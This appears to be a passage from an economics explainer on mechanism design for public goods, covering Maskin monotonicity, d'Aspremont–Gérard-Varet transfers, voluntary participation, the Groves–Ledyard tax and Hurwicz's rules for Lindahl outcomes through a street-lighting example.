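Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. With at least three people, a mechanism can implement any monotonic goal that also satisfies no veto power, a condition requiring the designer to accept any outcome that everyone, except perhaps one person, ranks first. This condition holds automatically when money is involved, because each person most wants to receive all the money, so no two people share a favourite outcome. Maskin's original proof of this part was incomplete, and others filled the gap in the 1980s.

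In a standard mechanism for the proof, each person announces everybody's preferences, an outcome and a number. If all agree on the preferences and the outcome, and the outcome is acceptable for those preferences, it goes ahead. A lone dissenter can obtain a different outcome only if, according to the preferences the others announced, the dissenter likes it no better than the agreed one. If everyone agreed on false preferences that would lead to the wrong outcome, someone could therefore gain by objecting. If the disagreement is wider, whoever announced the highest number chooses the outcome. With only two people, there would be no way to tell which of them was the dissenter. The mechanism is impractical, but it shows what is possible in principle.

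### What people have to know

This mechanism also illustrates the main objection to Nash equilibrium. Maskin assumed complete information, so people who announce each other's preferences know them. Ana might have a fair idea of what lighting is worth to Ben and Carla, but she can't know this about everyone in a city. Even with simpler messages, she needs to predict what the others will send, which depends on what lighting is worth to them.

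Defenders of Nash equilibrium reply that people may reach it without this knowledge if they can revise their messages. Each neighbour sees the others' latest messages and chooses the best reply, which requires knowing only their own value and the rules. When nobody wants to change their message again, the messages form a Nash equilibrium.

Lindahl's rule provides an example, although its equilibrium is inefficient. If S is the sum of the other two people's latest reports, person i's best reply is

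m_i = (3a_i − 2S + 24)/5.

Suppose the neighbours start with honest reports of 8, 10 and 12 and then revise them in turn, first Carla, then Ana, then Ben.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| After one round | 3.68 | 7.41 | 4.80 |
| After two rounds | 3.61 | 6.33 | 7.56 |
| After three rounds | 3.86 | 6.05 | 8.02 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 6 | 8 |

After three rounds, all three reports are within 0.15 of the equilibrium, and nobody has learned anyone else's a.

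The reply depends on how people adjust. If the neighbours all revise their honest reports at once, their new reports are 0.8, 2.8 and 4.8, which add up to less than 12, so the lamp goes out. The example also assumes that everyone looks only one step ahead. If Carla realised that Ana and Ben would respond to her report, she might choose a different one to influence them. Dasgupta and colleagues list freedom from such stability problems among the advantages of dominant strategies. A designer who settles for Nash equilibrium must therefore show both that the equilibrium is efficient and that people who don't know each other's preferences will find it.

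## Transfers based on expected effects, and the choice to stay out

A designer who accepts a Bayesian equilibrium, in which honesty is best only on average, can balance the budget. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed crediting each person with the expected effect of their report on the others, rather than its actual effect. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Kenneth Arrow independently developed a similar rule, also published in 1979.

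### How the payments work

Carla's credit under a Groves transfer depends on all three reports, so the council often can't recover the money without disturbing somebody's incentives. Under the new rule, her credit depends only on her own report. The council takes that report, averages over all the figures that Ana and Ben might have, and credits her with the net value they can expect. Ana and Ben can't influence the credit, so the council can charge it to them without disturbing their incentives.

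Write E_i(m_i) for the credit of person i. The payment is

T_i = c·y/n − E_i(m_i) + [sum over everyone else of E_j(m_j)]/(n − 1).

The other n − 1 people fund each person's credit in equal shares, so the credits and charges cancel and the payments add up to c·y. This holds for any value functions, even if people lie.

Honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium. If Ana and Ben are honest, Carla's average payoff is her own expected net value plus theirs, minus a charge she can't change. As with Groves transfers, Carla's lie can't raise the combined net value in any single case, so it can't raise the average either.

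On the street, suppose everyone believes that each neighbour's figure is drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of 10. Let r be Carla's reported figure minus her cost share of 4, and let q be the sum of the same quantity for Ana and Ben. The lamp burns for (r + q)/3 hours, which gives Ana and Ben a combined net value of

(q·r + 2q² − r²)/9.

Since q averages 12, Carla's credit is a constant minus (r − 6)²/9, or a constant minus (m − 10)²/9 in terms of her report m. Someone who reports the average figure, 10, gets the largest credit, and the credit falls as the report moves away from 10 in either direction.

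| | Payment, first version | Gain | Payment, second version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 2/9 | 5 7/9 | 24 8/9 | −6 8/9 |
| Ben | 23 5/9 | 18 4/9 | 22 2/9 | 19 7/9 |
| Carla | 24 2/9 | 29 7/9 | 24 8/9 | 41 1/9 |
| Sum | 72 | 54 | 72 | 54 |

The payments differ only slightly from an equal split, but that is enough to make honest reporting each neighbour's best choice on average. A neighbour who reports m instead of a expects to lose (m − a)²/6, the same as under the Groves transfer.

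### What the council has to know

Honesty is no longer best in every case. If Carla learned that Ana's figure was 8 and Ben's was 10, she would gain only 0.07 by reporting 12⅔ instead of her true figure of 12. She would gain because Ana and Ben together want less light than the council assumes from its averages.

A council that is wrong about the averages does more damage. Suppose the neighbours all know that the mean figure is 8, but the council calculates the credits with a mean of 10. In equilibrium each neighbour then exaggerates by 0.8, and the lamp burns 0.8 hours too long. The street loses about 1 as a result, compared with the 24 that three average neighbours could have gained between them. A Groves transfer does not require the council to estimate the mean.

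In their early version of the rule for firms sharing an input, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assumed that the central agency knows every firm's beliefs about the others. If the agency had to ask for these beliefs, the firms could lie about them too, and some of the results would no longer hold.

The simple formula also assumes that people's values are independent, so that no one can infer anything about another person's value from their own. In *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet suggest that this assumption could be justified if people's values were known to come from a random process with a given law. The assumption is hard to defend if Carla wants more light on her street because of a burglary next door, since she would expect Ben to want more light too.

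D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that, with finitely many possible values, an efficient, balanced rule exists under a condition on beliefs much weaker than independence. A later survey, *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* by d'Aspremont, Cremer and Gerard-Varet, concludes that such rules "nearly always" exist. The designer can take a Groves rule and add a second set of payments solely to balance the budget. These payments depend on the beliefs, so the council still has to know what those beliefs are.

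### A neighbour who expects to lose

In the second version of the example, Ana's figure is 6. When she decides whether to join, she doesn't know the others' figures, so what matters is her average payoff. For a neighbour with figure a, this is

(a + 8)²/6 − 36,

which is 18 for someone with a figure of 10 and −3⅓ for Ana. Anyone with a figure below about 6.7 expects to lose compared with a dark street.

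If the neighbours could sign up before learning their own figures, all three would, because each would gain at least 18 on average. But people usually know roughly how much they want a street lamp by the time someone proposes one.

A different set of payments would not help. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that with independent beliefs and smoothly varying values and payments, the requirements of efficiency and honesty determine each person's expected transfer up to a constant. If every neighbour's figure could lie anywhere from 6 to 14, the council would have to promise each of them an extra 3⅓ to be sure that they all join. The total of 10 would have to come from outside the street. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore describes the rule as feasible only if participation is mandatory.

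### When everyone has a veto

The conflict that leaves a gap of 10 on a street that gains about 54 can block almost every project in a large group. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, and these values are independent. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile project goes to zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

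Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, give a short proof for the case where each person has one of two possible values. As an example, suppose a street of 101 households is deciding whether to install lighting that costs 606, or 6 each. Each household values the lighting at either 16 or 4, with equal probability. The total value is almost certain to exceed the cost, since this requires only 17 high-value households.

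Let p be the chance that the lighting goes ahead if a given household reports 4, and p + d the chance if it reports 16. The report can matter only when the other 100 households' reports leave the decision close enough for this one to change it. The most likely number of high values among those households is 50, which has a probability of only 8%, so d can be at most 0.08 under any rule.

A household with a value of 4 pays at most 4p on average, because otherwise it would use its veto. A household with a value of 16 could pretend to have a value of 4, so it pays at most 16d more. The average payment is therefore at most 4p + 8d. The expected cost per household is 6 times the overall chance of lighting, which is p + d/2. Covering the cost requires

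6p + 3d ≤ 4p + 8d,

so p is at most 2.5d, and the overall chance of lighting is at most 3d, or 24%. With 10,001 households the limit is 2.4%, and with a million it is about 0.24%. High-value households would have to subsidise the rest, but they have little reason to admit to a high value when their report hardly affects the decision.

The proof requires the cost per household to exceed the lowest possible value. If everyone were known to value the lighting at 6 or more, nobody would veto an equal bill. The proof also requires the cost to grow with the group, as it does when a longer street needs more lamps. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) studies goods whose cost does not depend on how many people use them, which is roughly true of a lighthouse. If the efficient amount stays bounded as the number of users grows, voluntary schemes can come close to it. If it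 keeps growing, the best voluntary scheme can provide more and more of the good and still fall further short of the efficient amount.

Independence of values also matters. Economists have shown that if people's values are even slightly correlated, a designer can in theory achieve almost anything by making each person's payment a kind of bet on the others' reports. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt this would work in practice, because the designer would have to know what each person believes about each neighbour. They therefore consider only anonymous rules, which depend on how many people report each value, not who reports it. Under such rules, voluntary agreement still fails in large groups, even when people know a good deal about those living near them. They concede that some readers will see this only as a limitation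 of anonymous rules.

They cite the history of American oil as support. Separate owners who drill into one field do better by running it as a single unit, and people generally agreed that this was efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, English villages enclosed open fields and drained marshes much earlier than French villages, which, unlike English ones, required unanimity for such decisions. Citing work by the historians Grantham and Rosenthal, the Academy suggests that this may partly explain why English farm productivity grew faster between 1600 and 1800.

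Both histories fit the theorem, but they are better evidence that requiring unanimity hinders projects than that private information is the reason. A landowner with a veto can hold out for a larger share even when everyone knows what the drainage is worth to him, and England and France differed in much besides their voting rules.

### Staying out while the lamp burns

Anyone who vetoes the good also goes without it, so they have something to lose by refusing. On a real street, though, Ana could refuse to sign and still walk home under a lamp that Ben and Carla pay for.

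Suppose those who sign choose the amount of lighting that is best for them as a group and pay their Lindahl shares, while anyone who stays out pays nothing. If Ana stays out, Ben and Carla buy 5 hours instead of 6, and her net benefit rises from 18 to 27.5.

| Who stays out | Hours | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Carla's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
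| Ana | 5 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 48 |
| Carla | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.5 |
| Two or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one of the three neighbours stays out, the other two do better to stay in, since the street would be dark if a second one left. There are therefore three equilibria with a single free rider, and each neighbour would like to be the free rider. If two of them stay out, each hoping that the other will give in, nobody gets any light.

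No division of the joint gain, by Lindahl shares or any other rule, could give each of the three neighbours as much as they would get by being the only one to leave. Those amounts are 27.5, 32 and 31.5, which add up to 91, while the whole joint gain is only 54.

Whether people sign therefore depends on what they expect to happen if they refuse. If Ana thinks the scheme will collapse without her, she compares 18 with nothing and signs. If she thinks the others will carry on, she compares 18 with 27.5 and stays out.

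On the street of three, the loss is fairly small if only one person leaves, but it grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose every household has a figure of 10 and an hour of lighting costs 4 per household, so that 6 hours are always efficient. With three households, two sign and the street achieves 89% of the possible gain. With thirty, the largest group that no member wants to leave has 13 households, which buy about 46 minutes of light and achieve 24% of the possible gain for the street. With three hundred, the street achieves less than 3%. In each case, the group shrinks until one more departure would leave the street unlit.

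### Compulsion

The usual response to both problems is taxation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences holds that the failure of unanimous agreement helps to justify paying for public goods through taxes. If everyone must take part, the expected-effect rule provides the efficient amount and balances the budget, though Ana may end up worse off.

Compulsion also makes simpler rules possible. Ledyard and Palfrey show that in their two-value setting, a vote can replace the transfers. The group decides in advance how many yes votes the project needs. If the project passes, a lottery selects who pays, or everyone pays an equal tax if the cost can be divided. On the street of 101 households, an equal tax of 6 gives households that value the project at 16 a reason to vote yes and those that value it at 4 a reason to vote no. A threshold of 17 yes votes then always leads to the efficient decision.

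With exactly 17 yes votes, however, 17 households gain 10 each and 84 lose 2 each. The net gain is 2, and a large majority has paid for something it voted against. Ledyard and Palfrey note that such schemes may require the power to confiscate. In a large group, even a more elaborate rule can't shift much of the burden to those who benefit most, because a high-value household can claim a low value. Since its report hardly affects the decision, it will do so unless the payments for high and low reports are almost equal. A tax based on income or property could still distinguish between households, because it does not depend on what they say about lighting.

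### Exclusion

The other reply is to exclude people who don't pay. This is hardly possible with a street lamp, but it can be done with parks, films and broadcasts. Exclusion gives people who value the good highly a reason not to understate that value, because they might lose access to the good.

A rule called serial cost sharing uses this threat. Everyone reports a value, and the council looks for the largest group whose members would each be willing to pay an equal share of the cost. Those people pay and use the good, and everyone else goes without. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the budget balances and nobody loses by taking part. But the rule is inefficient, because it excludes people whose use would cost nothing and its equal shares can block a worthwhile project. For example, if a good costs 12 and three people value it at 5.5, 5.5 and 3, their total value is 14. But the third person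 won't pay 4, and the other two won't pay 6 each, so the good isn't provided.

*An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods* (Gailmard and Palfrey, 2005) compares this rule with two forms of voluntary pledging that exclude nobody. Subjects knew their own value for the good but not the others'. Under both forms, the group got the good if the pledges covered its cost. One form returned any excess to the contributors in proportion to their pledges, and the other returned none.

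Under serial cost sharing, subjects behaved much as the theory predicts, whereas the results for the pivotal tax were poor. Even so, pledging with rebates produced significantly more efficient outcomes than serial cost sharing or pledging without rebates. Subjects pledged more when they could get the excess back, and some pledged more than the good was worth to them, which can never help them and may cost them money. Without rebates they pledged less, and pledging did worse than serial cost sharing unless the excess money counted as a benefit. Pledging also let people who valued the good highly pay more than those who valued it less, which equal shares rule out.

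This ranking need not hold in large groups. Pledging with rebates is voluntary, balances the budget and excludes nobody, so on the street of 101 households it can't provide lighting more than 24% of the time in equilibrium. If the street could exclude non-payers, serial cost sharing would provide lighting whenever at least 38 households valued it at 16, which happens more than 99% of the time. With 50 such households, each would pay about 12 and gain about 4. The other 51 would be excluded, and the street's total gain would be 194 out of a possible 398.

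## The Groves–Ledyard tax

The expected-effect rule balances the budget, but the council has to know what people believe about each other. Groves and Ledyard's 1977 rule balances it without that knowledge, and its outcome is efficient in Nash equilibrium. But honesty is not a dominant strategy under this rule, and each neighbour's best message usually depends on what the others send.

### One number each

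Each person sends a single number, m_i, which is how much of the public good they would add to what the others have asked for. It can be negative if they want less. The council provides the sum of the messages, y, and person i pays

T_i = (c/n)·y + (γ/2)·[((n − 1)/n)·(m_i − μ_i)² − s_i²].

Here μ_i is the mean of the other people's messages, and s_i² is their variance, the sum of their squared distances from μ_i divided by n − 2. The rule therefore needs at least three people. The council fixes the positive number γ in advance.

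The first term is an equal share of the cost. If γ were zero, it would be the whole payment, and each neighbour would pay 4 per hour. Ana would then want 4 hours, Ben 6 and Carla 8. Each of them can reach any total by changing their own message, so Carla would add hours, Ana would subtract them, and they would never settle. Groves and Ledyard point out that any equilibrium of this simpler rule would be efficient, but one will rarely exist. An equilibrium would require everyone's marginal value to equal their fixed cost share at the same amount.

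The second term removes this deadlock by charging people for sending a message far from the others' average. If Carla asks for more than the others, each further hour costs her more than 4. If Ana asks for less, cutting another hour saves her less than 4. Their demands can therefore meet at a single amount.

The last term reduces each person's tax according to how much the others' messages disagree. Like h_i in a Groves transfer, it doesn't depend on the person's own message, so it doesn't affect their incentives in the street example. It returns the money that the second term collects.

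### Why the budget always balances

Let d_i be the distance of person i's message from the average of all n messages, and let D be the sum of the squares of these distances. Person i's message is further from the others' average than from the overall average, by a factor of n/(n − 1), so

((n − 1)/n)·(m_i − μ_i)² = n·d_i²/(n − 1).

The variance of the others' messages can be written in the same terms:

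s_i² = [D − n·d_i²/(n − 1)]/(n − 2).

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives a shorter form of the payment:

T_i = (c/n)·y + (γ/2)·(n·d_i² − D)/(n − 2).

The payments sum to c·y, because the terms n·d_i² add up to n·D and the rule subtracts D once for each of the n people. They therefore cover the cost exactly, whether or not the messages are an equilibrium.

The short form also shows that people whose squared distance from the average exceeds the group's mean squared distance pay extra, and the others receive that money. If γ is 12 and Ana, Ben and Carla send 1, 2 and 6, they get 9 hours, which cost 108. Ana pays 24, Carla pays 114 and Ben receives 30.

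### Why the amount is efficient

If person i raises m_i slightly, y rises by the same amount. Their share of the cost rises at the rate c/n, and their penalty changes at the rate γ·d_i. At their best message, these extra payments equal their marginal value:

v_i′(y) = c/n + γ·d_i.

In equilibrium this holds for everyone. When the n equations are added up, the distances d_i cancel, because distances from an average always sum to zero. What remains is

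v_1′(y) + v_2′(y) + … + v_n′(y) = c,

which is the Samuelson condition. γ has dropped out, so it doesn't affect how much of the good people get in equilibrium.

This derivation assumes quasi-linear preferences, but Groves and Ledyard's proof does not, so it also covers people whose value for lighting depends on their income, for whom Groves transfers fail. Groves and Ledyard also prove a converse, that under standard conditions any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium of the rule if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way.

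Solving the equation for person i's message gives

m_i = y/n + [v_i′(y) − c/n]/γ,

a formula that Healy and Yang, in *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, extend to a wider family of rules. On the street, y is 6 and the marginal values are a_i − 6, so each neighbour sends 2 + (a_i − 10)/γ. Ana and Carla each pay 24 + 2/γ, and Ben pays 24 − 4/γ.

| γ | Messages (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Payments | Gains |
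|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 26, 20, 26 | 4, 22, 28 |
| 3 | 1⅓, 2, 2⅔ | 24⅔, 22⅔, 24⅔ | 5⅓, 19⅓, 29⅓ |
| 12 | 1⅚, 2, 2⅙ | 24⅙, 23⅔, 24⅙ | 5⅚, 18⅓, 29⅚ |

In every row, one more hour would cost Ana 2, Ben 4 and Carla 6. These are the Lindahl shares, but they apply only to the last hour. Under Lindahl's rule, Ana would pay 2 for each of the six hours, or 12 in total. Here she pays about twice that.

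### The hidden Groves transfer

At γ = 3 the payments are the same as the balanced Groves payments for the street. Groves and Ledyard show that this is no coincidence. They interpret a message m_i as shorthand for a whole value function,

(γ·m_i + c/n)·y − γ·y²/(2n),

and their rule is the Groves rule applied to the functions that people report in this way. According to Healy and Yang, this is how they found it. They started with a Groves rule that let people report only quadratic values, a case in which the budget can balance, and simplified the algebra.

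In the shorthand, marginal value falls by γ/n per unit. True marginal values on the street fall by 1 per hour, so the shorthand can represent them exactly when γ = 3. A neighbour's best message is then (a_i − 4)/3 whatever the others send, so it is a dominant strategy.

For other values of γ nobody can report their true value function. A neighbour can at best report a function with the right marginal value at the amount the street ends up with. At γ = 12, for example, Carla's equilibrium message represents a marginal value of 30 − 4y, which equals her true marginal value of 12 − y at 6 hours. Which message gives the right marginal value depends on what the others send, so there is no dominant strategy. This is why Hurwicz's impossibility theorem for dominant strategies doesn't rule out a balanced budget here.

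The result assumes that people take the others' messages as given. Groves and Ledyard acknowledge that a more sophisticated person could gain by considering how the others will respond. Suppose that γ is 12 and that Carla always behaves like someone whose a is 15. Once Ana and Ben have adjusted, the lamp burns for 7 hours, and Carla is 0.75 better off than if she had followed her true preferences. The street as a whole loses 1.5. Groves and Ledyard defend their assumption as the natural counterpart of the usual assumption about private markets, that buyers take prices as given, even though a large buyer could gain by considering how their own purchases affect the price.

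### What Ana loses

In the second version of the example, Ana's a is 6 and Carla's is 14. The street still gets 6 hours, and Ana pays 24 + 8/γ for lighting worth 18 to her, so she loses 6 + 8/γ. A larger γ reduces the loss, but never below the 6 she would lose under an equal split.

Ana could keep the street dark by sending a large negative number, but this would not help her. At γ = 12, Ben and Carla send 2 and 2⅓. To cancel their hours, Ana would have to send −4⅓, and the penalty for being so far from their average would be about 169.

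The cost shares don't have to be equal. If the council charged Ana, Ben and Carla 0, 4 and 8 per hour, all three would send 2, nobody would owe a penalty, and they would pay exactly the Lindahl amounts. But as with Clarke's tax, the council would need to know the marginal values in advance. Healy and Yang instead add to each payment a small personal price that depends on the messages of particular other people. The modified rule is still efficient and balanced. When γ is large, the person who wants the good least does better on average than under the original rule, though not in every case.

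### When income matters

With quasi-linear preferences there is only one equilibrium. Bergstrom, Simon and Titus (1983), in *Counting Groves-Ledyard equilibria via degree theory*, found many equilibria if people enjoy private spending more when there is more of the public good. Page and Tassier (2008), in *On the Existence and Stability of Inefficient Boundary Equilibria*, give the example of spending on a beach house, which is worth more when the sea is clean.

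Suppose everyone in a group has the same wealth and tastes. In one equilibrium, they all send the same message. In the others, a minority sends a low message and the majority sends a high one. The members of the minority are further from the average, so they pay penalties, and the majority receives the money. With less left to spend, the minority has less reason to want a cleaner sea, so its members keep asking for less. If γ is small enough, there is such an equilibrium for every possible minority. A group of three has three such equilibria, and a group of eleven has 1,023.

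All these equilibria provide an efficient amount, although identical people end up paying very different sums. Page and Tassier found that they are also unstable, so a small disturbance moves people away from them. The majority can then increase its income by asking for still more, and the minority responds by asking for still less. More seriously, if the council sets a lowest allowed message, the minority can get stuck there, in an equilibrium that is stable but inefficient. Page and Tassier noticed these inefficient equilibria because their simulated agents kept ending up in them. A sufficiently large γ eliminates both kinds of equilibrium because it makes any lasting difference between messages too expensive.

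Income effects also raise the question of whether an equilibrium exists. Groves and Ledyard describe a case in which all but one person are identical and want to spend nearly all their income on public goods. The exceptional person pays for being different and receives no credit because the others all agree. The others may bankrupt that person without meaning to. Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, proved that an equilibrium exists in a wide class of economies. Their conditions are slightly stronger than those for a Lindahl equilibrium and include the assumption that every efficient outcome leaves people with more than some minimum amount of private goods, which rules out bankruptcy.

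### Finding the equilibrium

γ doesn't affect the amount of lighting in equilibrium, but it largely determines whether the neighbours get there. Suppose that in each round all three send the best reply to the others' previous messages. If their total is one hour short of 6, the gap in the next round is that hour multiplied by

2(γ − 3)/(2γ + 3).

A negative result means that they overshoot.

| γ | Starting total | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
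|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.25 | 4.44 | 7.95 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.51 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 5 | 5.33 | 5.56 | 5.70 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.04 | 5.09 | 5.13 |

If γ is small, all three try to correct the same shortfall, and together they add too much. When γ is below 0.75, the swings in the total grow from round to round. If γ is large, nobody wants to stray far from the others, so the total moves slowly. In the limit as γ increases, everyone copies the others' average and the total stays where it started.

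### Tests with small groups

Vernon Smith tested a simplified version of the rule, with γ = 1 and groups of five and eight. It balanced the budget only in equilibrium. Ronald Harstad and Michael Marrese first used Smith's γ with groups of three and a different way of taking turns, and the budget didn't balance out of equilibrium either. Later they used the full rule, with γ = 0.67 for groups of three and γ = 3 for groups of four.

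Chen and Plott (1996) argued in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism* that these experiments could not show the effect of γ, because Harstad and Marrese had changed it only slightly and changed the group size at the same time. They also objected that Smith, Harstad and Marrese had paid subjects only once the whole group agreed. Messages sent before that point did not affect subjects' pay, so subjects could use them to bluff.

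Chen and Plott therefore kept the group size at five and compared γ = 1 with γ = 100. They paid subjects for every round after the first five, whether or not the group had settled. In each of four experiments, five students at the California Institute of Technology played 25 or 26 paid rounds with each value of γ, and half of the groups started with γ = 100. The good cost 5 per unit, the efficient amount was 5 units, and one of the five subjects lost money from every unit provided. Because the rule doesn't guarantee voluntary participation, Chen and Plott gave everyone some money to start with. The subjects also signed an agreement to work off any overall loss in the laboratory at $7 an hour.

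| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum joint payoff | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Average amount provided | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| Rounds with exactly 5 units | 28% | 47% |
| Equilibrium messages | 38% | 80% |
| Best replies to the previous round | 40% | 80% |

The difference in joint payoffs is small partly because penalties only move money within the group and because joint payoffs fall little when the amount is slightly wrong, as on the street. The subjects' messages show the effect of γ more clearly. With γ = 100, every subject chose the equilibrium message more often than any other, but with γ = 1 only half did.

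Chen and Plott attribute the difference to the size of the incentives. With γ = 1, a subject who sent a slightly wrong message often lost almost nothing. For the subject who disliked the good, the equilibrium message was −1, but −2 earned the same payoff after rounding whenever the sum of the others' messages was between 3 and 5.

The equilibrium was also easier to find with γ = 100 than with γ = 1. With γ = 1, the five subjects had to send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. With γ = 100, they all had to send 1, which is a fifth of the efficient amount and an obvious number to agree on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the simpler equilibrium.

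Chen and Plott's response formulas for their subjects imply that, with γ = 1, a group whose members always replied to the previous round would have swung further and further from the equilibrium. The real groups still achieved 91% of the maximum payoff. One reason may be that people considered more than the last round, since averaging over earlier rounds dampens the swings. Best replies to the average of all earlier rounds account for 52% of the messages, compared with 40% for best replies to the previous round alone.

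Chen and Plott concluded that the rule can work in practice, at least in a simple setting with a single equilibrium. They warned against making γ as large as possible, because people would then copy each other. They left open which value is best.

### Large groups

Muench and Walker (1983), in *Are Groves-Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?*, doubted that a very large group could reach an efficient equilibrium, though they did not dispute that one exists. On the street of 300 residents used earlier for Clarke's tax, an hour of lighting costs 1,200. If γ is still 12 and the residents fall one hour short of the efficient amount, they overshoot it by about 22 hours in the next round, because all 300 respond at once, each adding about a thirteenth of an hour.

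Increasing γ in proportion to the number of people solves this problem. With γ = 1,200, the 300 residents close about a quarter of the gap in each round. But Muench and Walker pointed out that when γ is rescaled this way, people lose very little by copying the others' average. If Carla copies instead of sending her equilibrium message, she loses 0.28 on the street of three with γ = 12, but less than 0.002 on the street of 300 with γ = 1,200. If working out the best message takes any effort, she might as well copy. If everybody copies, though, nobody moves the total towards the efficient amount.

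Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents*, tested the rescaled rule on simulated groups of 5, 50 and 100. Each agent keeps a list of 200 possible messages. After every round, it occasionally tries out new ones. It also copies those that would have earned more in that round, then picks its next message from the list, favouring those with higher payoffs. Arifovic and Ledyard had earlier found that this model matched human subjects' behaviour in groups of five.

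With five agents and γ = 50, all messages were within 0.1 of their equilibrium values after about 11 rounds on average. This took 26 rounds with γ = 10 and 73 with γ = 260. An intermediate value therefore worked best, which partly answers Chen and Plott's open question. The agents also reached equilibrium at γ = 10, although the standard theoretical guarantees for these preferences require γ to be at least 30.

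Groups of 100 needed only slightly longer when γ was twenty times as large. They took about 33 rounds at γ = 200, 15 at γ = 1,000 and 79 at γ = 5,200. Arifovic and Ledyard concluded that group size hardly matters as long as γ grows with it.

This largely answers the worry about instability, but the test was less strict for large groups. The efficient amount was 5 units in every group, so with 100 agents each equilibrium message was only about 0.05. An agent that sent 0 would have been within the permitted error of 0.1, and if all 100 had done so, the group would have provided nothing. The simulation also doesn't address tiny incentives. The agents compare payoffs exactly and without effort, so a difference of 0.002 is enough for them to prefer one message to another, but human residents might not notice it.

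## The Hurwicz and Walker rules for reaching Lindahl shares

Under the Groves–Ledyard tax, the Lindahl shares apply only to the last hour of lighting, and Ana can be worse off than with no lighting. In *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979), Hurwicz wanted an outcome function whose Nash equilibria are exactly the Lindahl outcomes, so that people pay their Lindahl share for every unit they get and nobody loses by taking part.

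### Prices that other people set

To stop people from manipulating their own prices, as they can under Lindahl's procedure, Hurwicz let only the other people's messages set each person's price. A rule of this kind asks each person for two numbers, a proposed amount of the good, x_i, and a proposed price, p_i, which can't be negative. The neighbours form a circle in which Ben follows Ana, Carla follows Ben and Ana follows Carla. The council provides the average of the proposed amounts, and person i's price per unit is

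c/n + p_(i+1) − p_(i+2),

where i+1 is the next person in the circle and i+2 the one after that. Person i also pays a penalty of

p_i·(x_i − x_(i+1))²

for disagreeing with the next person about the amount, and receives the penalty that the next person pays. The budget always balances, because each proposed price raises one person's price and lowers another's by the same amount, and every penalty goes to somebody in the group.

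Ana can't change the price she pays, but she can avoid the penalty at no cost by proposing a price of zero. She can then get any amount of light she wants by adjusting x_i. In equilibrium, Ana, Ben and Carla must therefore each be getting the amount they would buy at their personal prices, so the result is a Lindahl outcome.

On the street, all three propose 6 hours in equilibrium. Ana proposes a price of 2, Ben 0 and Carla 2, so their personal prices are 2, 4 and 6. But once the proposed amounts agree, the penalties are zero whatever prices people propose, so Ana would do just as well by proposing 5 instead of 2. Ben's personal price would then fall to 1 and Carla's would rise to 9, and they would no longer want the same amount of light. The equilibrium therefore depends on Ana proposing 2, although she has no particular reason to. *Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012) uses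 price and quantity proposals of this type, and in its three-person example any price proposal is likewise a best reply at the equilibrium amounts.

The circle needs at least three people. Hurwicz (1979), in *Balanced outcome functions yielding Walrasian and Lindahl allocations at Nash equilibrium points*, also treated groups of two. According to Tian (1993), in *Implementing Lindahl Allocations by a Withholding Mechanism*, Kwan and Nakamura later proved that under any balanced rule that reaches the Lindahl outcomes for two people, a tiny change in a message must sometimes make the amount or the payments jump.

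### Why the payments must be Lindahl payments

Hurwicz also studied which outcomes any rule could reach in Nash equilibrium, and found that he had little choice but to aim for Lindahl outcomes. Suppose a rule works for a wide range of preferences, its equilibria are always efficient and leave nobody worse off than with no public good, and its equilibrium outcomes do not jump when preferences change slightly. Then, roughly, its equilibrium outcomes must include every Lindahl outcome that leaves everyone with some money. Showing that they include no other outcomes takes further assumptions.

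Maskin monotonicity explains why. Assume for simplicity that the rule has only one equilibrium outcome for each set of preferences. Suppose the neighbours on a second street also have marginal values of 2, 4 and 6 at 6 hours, but these values fall by only 0.01 with each extra hour. Six hours are still efficient, but they are worth 12.18, 24.18 and 36.18 to the three neighbours, hardly more than the Lindahl payments. Nobody will pay more than the light is worth to them, and the payments have to add up to 72, so Ana's payment must lie between 11.64 and 12.18.

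Marginal values on the original street are the same at 6 hours as on the second street but change faster on either side, so every other amount is less attractive relative to 6 hours. The second street's outcome therefore does not fall in anyone's ranking, and by Maskin's condition it must also be an equilibrium outcome on the original street. Repeating the argument with ever flatter marginal values on the second street narrows the range for Ana's payment until only 12 is left.

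The argument requires the rule to cover people with such flat values. If the council knew that everyone's marginal value falls by exactly 1 per hour, other payments would be possible.

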